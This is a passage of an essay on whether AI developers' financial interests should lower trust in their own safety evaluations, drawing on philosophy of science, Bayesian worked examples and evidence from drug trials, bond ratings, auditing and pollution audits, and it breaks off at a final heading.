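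- It treats its members as equals in intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from critical dialogue among all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power.

Longino adds that the last condition does not give everyone equal authority on every question regardless of training or past record. Toxicologists, for example, may still know more about rats than philosophers do. But a community that arbitrarily excludes a point of view damages its own knowledge.

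On this account, a risk report written entirely inside one company falls short even if every author is impartial, because the authors may share assumptions that none of them can see. METR's published critique of Anthropic's report on automated research moved the argument a little closer to Longino's ideal. Her last condition, equality between participants, remains difficult to meet because an outside critic who depends on the company for access is not its equal. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

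Longino's conditions describe an ideal that few scientific communities fully meet. They are still useful for comparing arrangements, because a report that outsiders can dispute in public comes closer to the ideal than one they cannot.

### Honest researchers in a biased field

The arguments so far all allow that money might influence a person's judgment, perhaps without their noticing. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how money can bias a field without influencing anyone's judgment.

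Their example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. These heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to prevent heart attacks. In the late 1970s Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, warned that the drugs might sometimes make matters worse. Lown's group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs. They measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

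Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle later identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth continued to receive funding, published a great deal, and chaired an industry-organized conference on how US regulators should evaluate the drugs. The quick measure became standard even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. They had probably killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before taking the companies' money, and the companies had chosen him because of those views.

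Holman and Bruner then built a computer simulation to check that selection alone could have this effect. Twenty simulated researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time on average, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, they:

- run 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think better;
- share their results with their contacts in the group;
- update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

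The researchers measure success in different ways, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method raises the drug's apparent success rate by more than three percentage points. Occasionally a newcomer replaces a researcher and adopts the method of an existing member of the group, most likely one who runs many trials. The company's money therefore produces more data that favor the drug and, over time, more researchers who use the methods that produce such data.

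The company's funding made the simulated researchers less likely, as a group, to settle on the better option, and more funding made the problem worse. Corruption could not explain this, because funding had no effect on how the researchers reasoned. The effect disappeared when they all used the same method, because the company could no longer select researchers by method.

A public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the group less accurate, because the company's money had made the researchers it favored more productive. The agency did much better if it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

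A simulation can show that this mechanism is possible, but only measurements of sponsored research can show how often a financial stake changes findings. This simulation also gives the company an advantage by assuming it knows from the start whose methods will favor its drug. The history of the heart drugs suggests that companies can sometimes tell which methods will favor them, especially when the convenient method is also much faster and cheaper.

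AI developers can select in the same way, because they hire their own testers and decide which outside evaluators get early access to a model. One evaluator might sincerely think a two-hour written task is enough, while another wants months of laboratory work with trained chemists. The written task is cheaper and less likely to delay a release. If developers keep choosing the evaluator who favors it, most published results will come from the shorter test, and newcomers will learn it as the normal way to test a model, even if neither evaluator changes their mind. To find out whether this is happening, someone would have to compare the methods of evaluators whom developers keep with the methods of those they drop.

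### Choices that interests can influence

A company that evaluates its own model makes at least five kinds of choice that could make the model look safer than it is:

- It chooses which dangers to look for. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from tests of individual models, since harm can also come from systems that the company never releases to the public.
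- It chooses how hard to try to draw out dangerous abilities. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in a hundred. Testers who allow one attempt and testers who allow a hundred can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.
- It chooses the threshold for calling a result dangerous, and it can change that threshold later, as Anthropic did for chemical and biological weapons.
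- It chooses when to stop. Suppose that a test flags a dangerous model half the time, and that after every alarm the staff look for a fault in the set-up and run the test again. If they stop at the first pass, the dangerous model has an 87.5% chance of passing within three runs. People can do this quite sincerely, because they tend to check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones.
- It chooses the wording. "We found no evidence of meaningful help" may be true after a very weak test, but many readers will take it to mean that the company found evidence of no meaningful help.

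These effects can add up. A company might make five individually defensible choices and end up with a reassuring result that few outside testers would have reached. The choices can also make the result less reassuring, for example if a company fears a scandal more than a delay.

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be skeptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has worked in other industries. They want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, not merely confirm results from the company's preselected methods. This recommendation fits the view that the main problem is the choice of tests, since checking the scores would be enough if the only worry were that companies might misreport them.

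### Whether critics need to mention money

Philosophers who separate a claim's origin from its justification have a good reply. Every fault on the list is an ordinary defect of evidence, whoever is responsible for it. Rats that don't respond to estrogen are a poor guide to the effects of an estrogen-like chemical. A critic can say that one attempt was too few, or that the staff should have counted all three runs, without mentioning the company's revenue. Doctors discovered the danger of the heart drugs through a trial that measured deaths, and industry-funded researchers played leading roles in it.

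This reply is right about what makes evidence bad, but it works only as far as the company discloses its choices. Critics could object to the rats only because they knew which strain the experimenters had used. A reader of a system card often can't tell how many attempts the testers allowed or whether they repeated a test after an alarming result. Outsiders who get access usually work under individual contracts, and according to Brundage and colleagues the public rarely sees the terms.

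Some effects of a company's position would be hard to see even in a fully disclosed report. A company that lists every test it ran will still leave out any danger that none of its staff thought of. Industrial selection is also invisible in a single report, because each researcher may have chosen their method honestly and be able to defend it. Critics can detect it only by comparing many studies, including some by people the industry did not choose. Knowing who paid for the work helps them decide which studies to compare, though it doesn't show which method is right.

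## The view that origin counts as evidence when the reader cannot check

On a third view, between these two, who makes a safety claim cannot make it true or false but does affect how much a reader learns from it. A reader who cannot see how the company tested the model has to estimate how likely the company was to publish a reassuring result whether or not the model was safe, and that estimate partly depends on the company's interests.

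### When an appeal to origin is a sound argument

In his 1963 textbook *Logic*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon discussed the genetic fallacy but allowed that some appeals to origin are sound. A sound appeal needs a premise that connects the origin with truth or falsehood. For example, if most of what someone says about a subject is false, their next statement about it is probably false too. An appeal to origin that leaves out this connection commits the fallacy.

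It can be hard to show that most beliefs with a given origin are false. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, gives the example of Andy, who believes that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities. A critic concludes that the belief is false because it is a symptom of Andy's paranoid schizophrenia. Even if the critic is right about the illness, people who worry about Andy may be monitoring him because of it. The critic could add that most beliefs with this cause are false, but Ward replies that this claim would need its own evidence.

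If Andy would believe he was being watched whether or not anyone was watching, his belief is not evidence either way. It would be evidence that nobody was watching only if he were more likely to believe it when nobody was. Similarly, a company's interest in a result can cancel the reassurance that readers would otherwise take from it. The result would be evidence of danger only if the company were more likely to call a dangerous model safe than a safe one, which hardly anyone believes.

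### What a selected report is worth

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, depending on how the person chose which flips to report.

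If the speaker picked those three flips before tossing the coin, the probability that it favors heads is 89%. If the speaker always looks for three heads to report, the probability is 59%, because even a coin that favors tails will usually produce three heads in ten flips. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%. The listener therefore has to consider how the speaker chose what to report, as well as the facts in the report.

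Some speakers would make the same claim whatever the facts were. *The Bottom Line*, a related post by Yudkowsky, compares someone who examines two boxes to find out which holds a diamond with someone who argues for whichever box has the higher-paying owner. The paid arguer's written conclusion is "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid". If a company would call its model safe whatever it found, its claim shouldn't change anyone's mind. The claim is better evidence if the company has to support it with a favorable test result, because a dangerous model may not produce one.

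### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that a test rates 90% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones "safe". Among 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous, so the test passes 720 safe models and 20 dangerous ones. If a tester with no stake in the outcome runs the test once and would have published either result, a "safe" rating lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 20/740, or about 2.7%.

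Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests and publishes one "safe" result if it gets any. A dangerous model fails all five tests with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its developer will have a favorable result to publish 41% of the time. The developer of a safe model will almost always have one. Among the 1,000 models, about 82 dangerous ones and nearly all 800 safe ones will have the same reassuring result to publish. The probability of danger given that result falls only to 82/882, or 9.3%.

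Suppose instead that the developer publishes all five results, and only one is "safe". The odds of danger start at 1 to 4. Each "dangerous" result multiplies them by nine, and the "safe" result divides them by nine. Together, the five results multiply the odds by 9³, or 729, which gives about 182 to 1, or a 99.5% probability of danger.

A reader who sees only the selected result could be looking at this same model. In about 7% of cases where a developer publishes one favorable result, the other four tests came out "dangerous". The reader's estimate of 9.3% is right on average across all cases where one favorable result is published, but badly wrong in these cases.

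A selected result is even weaker evidence when the developer has run more tests. If the developer runs twenty tests and shows one "safe" result, the probability of danger is 18%, barely below the starting probability. Readers seldom know how many tests the developer ran. If it was equally likely to have run one test or five, and would have published only "safe" results, the probability of danger is 6.3%.

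Publishing selectively also hurts a developer whose model is safe. If all five tests came out "safe" and the developer published them all, the reader's probability of danger would fall below one in 200,000, assuming the tests were independent. A reader who knows only that the developer picked its best result would still put the probability at 9.3%.

### How publication screens off the source

Yudkowsky explains in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) why a complete argument can make the authority of the person who makes it nearly irrelevant. An expert's belief is evidence that good arguments exist, but a reader who knows and understands those arguments learns little more from the fact that the expert accepts them.

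Publishing every run makes the source irrelevant in the same way. Once the reader has all five results, the probability of danger is 99.5%, whether the results came from the developer, a university or a campaign group. In symbols, P(danger | all results, source) = P(danger | all results). This agrees with the view that origin has no bearing on justification, but only for readers who have all the information needed for the calculation.

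The company's interests still matter when readers have only its word for something, such as how many tests it ran or how accurate they were. The company could register each test with an outside body before running it, which would give readers a better reason to believe the count. Five tests that share a flaw are weaker evidence than five independent ones, so readers need to know the methods as well as the results.

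Yudkowsky concedes that some reliance on authority is unavoidable. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the published argument omits, and judging a step in an argument may take years of experience. *Screening Off*, a short definition, makes the same exception when something other than the published arguments connects an expert's belief to the truth. A developer's staff may have worked with a model for months and noticed things that no test recorded. This is a reason to give their judgment more weight than a stranger's, although their interests count against doing so.

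### Predictions and severe tests

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory gets more support from data it predicted than from data scientists already had when they devised it. Peter Lipton argued that the order matters, even though the theory and data are the same in both cases, because a scientist who already knows the data can bend a theory to fit them, perhaps without noticing. Other people can't always detect this in the finished theory, so knowing whether the theory or the data came first gives them indirect evidence about whether it happened.

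Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober made a related argument in 2004, using the problem of fitting a curve to data. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point, including those that are off because of random error, but it will then predict new points badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. A successful prediction is evidence that the person who drew the curve avoided overfitting. But if readers already know that the person used a method that guards against it, they may learn nothing more from knowing whether the curve came before or after the data.

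The same reasoning applies to a company's thresholds. If a company decides before testing what score would count as dangerous, a passing score is fairly good evidence. If it decides afterwards, it may have put the threshold just above the score it got. The few readers who can judge the threshold on its merits don't need to know when the company set it.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives the history of a result a more fundamental role. She argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. In the worked example, a single test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time. Running five tests and publishing only the most favorable result catches it 59% of the time, so the same published result comes from a much less severe test.

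Mayo and many Bayesians disagree about whether readers who have every result still need to know what the company intended. If a company plans to test until it gets a favorable result and then publishes every run, the plan makes no difference under Bayes' rule, because the probability of those results depends only on how safe the model is. Mayo objects that such a plan changes how often the procedure would mislead people. The disagreement hardly matters when four out of five tests come out "dangerous", but it could matter when results are close. Developers can avoid it by publishing their testing plans with their results.

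### How novices can judge experts

Even a complete set of results is of little use to someone who cannot understand it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments of the two by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
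- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Arguments give a novice only limited help, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. But a novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can look better informed than they are. Similarly, a reader who knows no chemistry could check whether a developer answered the objections METR raised in its review of the developer's report.

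Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, it is reasonable to trust the other more. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to detect, because the experts a novice might consult about it probably share it too.

The number of experts who agree can also mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence for the guru's opinion. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In the worked example, a second, independent "safe" result would lower the probability of danger from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the probability would stay at 2.7% if the second evaluator read the first result and always endorsed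 it.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is hard to dispute when an evaluator would endorse anything, but few evaluators are like that. An evaluator who only reads the developer's analysis may still catch some errors, so their agreement is some evidence, though weaker than a fresh test.

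Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomers were right. Claims about catastrophic risk are harder to check this way. If a developer says a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and no disaster follows, that outcome would have been nearly as likely if the true chance were 5%.

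### When the cause of a belief should lower confidence in it

People inside a company may also wonder whether their position explains what they believe. Such an explanation isn't always a criticism of the belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

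Other causes of belief are more worrying. The philosopher G.A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford over Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard students tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he held his view because he had gone to Oxford. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reports that White traces such worries to disagreement, meaning that equally able people reached the opposite conclusion.

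Vavova replies that disagreement is only one kind of evidence that we have made a mistake, since a belief could be unreliable even if everyone shared it. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video, read some data about pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that half the videos contained hidden cues that led viewers to misread the data. A participant can't reasonably answer, "The data were compelling, so luckily I wasn't in that group," because the cues would have made the data seem compelling. The experimenters could also have been influenced without knowing it, but they have no evidence that they were, so they don't have the same reason to doubt their own view.

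Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. By "independent" she means that neither the reason nor any reply to it may rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. Suppose a company's testers learn that people in their position usually rate models as safer than outsiders do. They can't dismiss this by pointing to how good their own results look, but they could ask outsiders who don't know which company built the model to score the same transcripts.

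The principle also restricts critics. Money could always have influenced a tester, just as someone could always have hidden cues in a video, so critics need evidence that this kind of position makes mistakes more likely to justify lower confidence. Weaker suspicions can still matter. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from causes worry but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the worry is then a reason to do something about it, which for the reader of a system card might mean asking for the missing data.

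### Why a flat discount is a mistake

Casini and Landes (2025), in *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*, argue against the simplest way to allow for companies' interests in drug trials, which is to reduce the weight of every company's evidence by the same amount. Their model assumes that a conflict of interest affects a trial's result in two ways. Industry money can pay for a larger and better-designed trial, which makes the result more accurate. It can also bias the result in the sponsor's favor through choices that readers of the trial report can't see.

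Surveys cited by Casini and Landes suggest that a conflict of interest makes a favorable result between 1.3 and 4 times as likely. On their assumptions, better trial design alone could explain a ratio of at most 1.8, so the higher figures suggest bias as well. Better design makes a favorable result stronger evidence, while bias makes it weaker. Casini and Landes prove that, depending on the size of each effect, a favorable result from a conflicted trial can be either weaker or stronger evidence than one from an independent trial.

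The same is true of AI testing. Suppose the developer's better access to the model gives it a test that is right 98% of the time, while the outsider's test is right 90% of the time. The developer runs its test five times and shows only a favorable result. The probability of danger is then 2.3%, compared with 2.7% after a single, honestly reported favorable result from the outsider, so a reader who automatically preferred the outsider would be choosing slightly weaker evidence.

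### Critics, evaluators and campaigners

Developers have something to gain, but evaluators may also want further contracts, and campaigners may want attention or donations. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what novices should do when all the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from the novices' own, and suggests that we are often in this situation.

The arithmetic is the same for any source with a stake in the result. In the worked example, a disinterested "dangerous" result raises the probability of danger from 20% to 69%. If a campaigner has five results and shows only an unfavorable one, the probability rises only to 38%. The figure is the same for a developer that does this to make its model look alarming, perhaps to advertise the model's power or to win support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. Readers should therefore ask how likely the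 source of any warning was to issue it if the model was harmless.

People find it hard to be this even-handed. In an experiment in *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, people were more skeptical of scientific explanations of their own beliefs when the explanations appealed to abnormal functioning, but less skeptical of such explanations of beliefs they opposed. Someone who distrusts AI companies may similarly notice a developer's revenue and overlook a campaigner's need for donations.

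Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. People annoyed by an argument usually already know the best arguments for their own side. They have no reason to assume the other side is hiding something new, so they should give the argument its full weight. Someone who hears only one side of an unfamiliar question has much more reason for caution.

Opposed interests sometimes offset each other. Courts rely on this, since each side has a motive to present what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides. But this depends on how much each side presents. Suppose a developer and a campaigner both have the same five mixed results. If each publishes only one that helps its case, the reader learns only that the results were mixed, and the probability of danger stays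 at 20%. If each publishes every result that helps its case, the reader sees all five. In practice, campaigners rarely have access to a developer's unpublished tests, so they usually can't supply what it omits.

### What a consistent discount requires

A consistent reader would estimate how likely the source of any report, whoever it was, would have been to publish it if the model was dangerous, and how likely if the model was safe. The first probability divided by the second determines how much the report should change the reader's belief. The ratio is 1 to 9 for the disinterested source's "safe" result, about 1 to 2.4 for the developer's selected "safe" result, and about 2.4 to 1 for the campaigner's selected warning.

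Readers should discount a claim because of its source only where they can't check it. If a developer releases its full results but keeps its threat models secret, readers have reason to believe the scores but can still doubt the choice of threat models. The discount should also depend on what the source stands to gain from the particular claim. An evaluator who hopes for more work from a developer has a motive to report reassuring findings, while one whose funders worry about AI may have a motive to report alarming ones.

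The hardest part is estimating the probabilities. A reader who guesses them from a general feeling about AI companies is only expressing a prejudice as a number. Better estimates have to come from comparing the findings of people with and without a stake in the result who studied the same thing.

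## Whether a financial stake changes findings: evidence from medicine, finance and pollution audits

Most reports of clinical trials name the funder, so medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether a financial stake changes findings. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method. Researchers collect the trials of a class of drugs and compare the outcomes of industry-funded trials with those of the rest.

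Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four co-authors, combines 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of all independent trials favored a drug, about 64% of sponsored trials would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, and their conclusions were less likely to match their results.

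Those figures concern whether a product works. The review has little evidence on harm, which is what safety claims are about. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favorable results on side effects, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

### Poor method, and biased design and selection

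Reviewers of medical evidence normally judge a trial with a checklist. They check whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, kept patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug (blinding), followed the patients to the end, and reported every outcome. Cochrane found that sponsored trials did no worse than others on these measures and did better on blinding, so the checklist did not explain why they favored the sponsor.

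The checklist is designed to catch bias from faults in how researchers carry out a study. For example, doctors who know which patients received the drug may rate those patients as healthier. Bias from design and selection comes from how researchers choose the question, the comparison or the results to publish. For instance, a company could test a new painkiller against half the usual dose of an old one. Even if it randomized and blinded the patients perfectly, it would learn very little about which painkiller is better.

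Lisa Bero and her co-authors on the review thought a sponsor might influence a study in ways ranging from framing the question to putting "spin" on the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). Bero was concerned that no standard tool counts sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

At least some of the difference has an innocent explanation. Large trials are expensive, so a company may pay for one only when earlier evidence suggests that the drug works. Sponsored trials would then come out favorable more often even if nobody biased them. Cochrane could not rule this out because it compared different trials, often of different products. The size of the effect doesn't show bias either, since 1.27 is well below the 1.8 that Casini and Landes thought better trial design alone could explain. Cochrane's conclusion that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results is therefore somewhat stronger than its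 evidence.

A newer comparison has the same problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those it funded jointly with others. Outside partners may restrain a sponsor, but a company might also choose to fund trials of its most promising drugs alone.

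### What companies filed and what journals printed

Comparing two accounts of the same trials is one way to rule out the explanation that companies fund trials of drugs that are more likely to succeed. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could do this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own account of drug trials. A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application and say in advance how it will collect and analyze the data, so it can't quietly drop a trial that went badly. It later submits the results, including raw data, which FDA statisticians check.

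Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all. They then searched for a journal article on each trial, and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and they fared very differently:

- 22 never appeared;
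- 11 appeared in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive;
- 3 appeared as what they were.

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but according to the FDA, 51% had. The journals also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full data did, although the drugs still beat a placebo in the full data.

Readers can use counts like these to estimate how much to discount a selected report. A positive trial had a 97% chance of appearing in a journal as positive, compared with 31% for a trial that was not positive. An article reporting success was therefore only about three times as likely to appear if the trial had succeeded as if it had not.

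In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the outcome the company had named in advance. Two articles gave that outcome less prominence than one with a better result, and nine left it out. Nobody could have noticed this from the article alone, which may partly explain why Cochrane found no difference in selective reporting between sponsored and independent trials.

Turner and colleagues did not show that money caused the selective publication. They had no independent trials for comparison, and they could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. Researchers with nothing to sell also report selectively. In a follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues note that reporting bias also appears to exist in the social, biological and physical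 sciences. A positive result can help an academic's career much as it helps a company's sales. So an ordinary preference for positive results probably explains part of the apparent effect of a financial stake, though a commercial interest may strengthen that preference.

The follow-up covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. It found that the share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and that the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved. By the time of the newer drugs, medical journals and the US government had begun to require companies to register trials and report results. Those rules may have helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs is a small sample. The improvement also varied by drug. Journals published none of the five unsuccessful trials of vilazodone but all four of vortioxetine,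 so a reader who discounted every manufacturer's results equally would have been too harsh on vortioxetine's and too lenient on vilazodone's.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Bond ratings allow a cleaner test of the effect of payment itself, because two agencies often rate the same bond. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers.

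Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because Moody's was rating them too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that involved a greater conflict of interest, either because S&P could expect a higher fee or because the borrower was weaker and had more to gain from a better rating.

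Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimate the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the borrower roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. This is a modest effect for a complete change in who paid. The comparison also does not show whether S&P became too generous in 1974 or had been too harsh before.

Ratings paid for by investors may also be biased, because investors have interests too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings, although less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinize the result. A rating agency's owners may also influence its ratings. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) examined the period from 2001 to 2010, when two shareholders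 together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favorable ratings to companies in which those shareholders had important investments. Changing who pays for ratings may therefore change the direction of a bias without removing it.

### Bias without dishonesty

S&P's analysts might have known that they were pleasing a customer. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most professionals in this position don't know. They review earlier research and propose a theory, which they call moral seduction, about the accountants who check companies' financial reports. Those companies hire and fire their own auditors, and many auditors later take jobs with clients.

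The theory relies on other habits of judgment besides the tendency to check unwelcome evidence more closely. People are readier to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and approving is most of what an auditor does. Small concessions can then lead to larger ones, because an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year has to allow something slightly worse the next year or admit to a mistake. In a hypothetical case described by Moore and colleagues, the auditor and client are engaged in a cover-up by the fourth year. A team that tests AI models could make similar concessions, since rejecting a weak test for a new model may mean admitting that the test was too weak for the last one.

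When US regulators held hearings on auditing in 2000, accounting lobbyists pointed out nobody had shown that an auditor's consulting work for a client had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that showing this is nearly as hard as showing that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. If the bias is unconscious, there won't be an incriminating memo. This is a fair reply, but it means the evidence has to come from comparing groups. Some studies found that high consulting fees biased auditors' judgment, and others disputed it.

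In the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors judged five difficult accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The cases were hypothetical, and the investor's auditors may have been too strict, so the difference doesn't show who was biased. But the difference appeared among experienced professionals who had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

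In the second experiment, members of the public acted as buyers, sellers and their advisers in the sale of a company. Independent experts had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. Sellers' advisers said $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers said $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but guessed that it had moved their figure by less than $1 million.

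The advisers' private valuations leaned towards the client whether they received a flat fee, shared in the client's gains or hoped for future business, with no significant difference between the three groups. With about 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of how they were paid. Still, working for one side was enough to produce a bias. If the same is true of AI testers, no longer paying them in shares would remove one financial interest, but working for the developer could still bias them.

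Critics and defenders of the auditing profession disagreed about whether incomplete evidence justified reform. The scholar Nelson wanted to collect more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The dispute was as much about inductive risk (how much evidence to require, given the consequences of being wrong) as about auditors.

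### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives changes their reports comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons and reports to the pollution regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

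Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different rules. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half to receive four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
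- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated ones earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the remaining plants to see how auditors behaved under the old rules. Auditors had reported boiler dust over the legal limit at 7% of these plants, but the colleges found it over the limit at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, though few of the true values were in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

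The new rules cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings,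 the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Each plant in the treatment group received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes one at a time, and some of the changes would probably have failed on their own. If plants could choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business, even with occasional checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor paid from the pool could skip the work, keep the fee and take a bribe as well.

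There are some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped just as auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers introduced the bonus at all those plants at once, so another change at the same time might explain the jump. Under the old rules, auditors also seemed to report more accurately after one of their client plants had received a surprise check.

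The improvement in the pollution audits might have come mostly from the checks, and only a little from changing who paid the auditors. The bond ratings help to isolate the effect of payment, because the main change at S&P in 1974 was who paid. Together, the two studies make it likely that payment influences findings and that checking can greatly reduce that influence. Neither shows how well checking would work while the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

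### What carries over to AI

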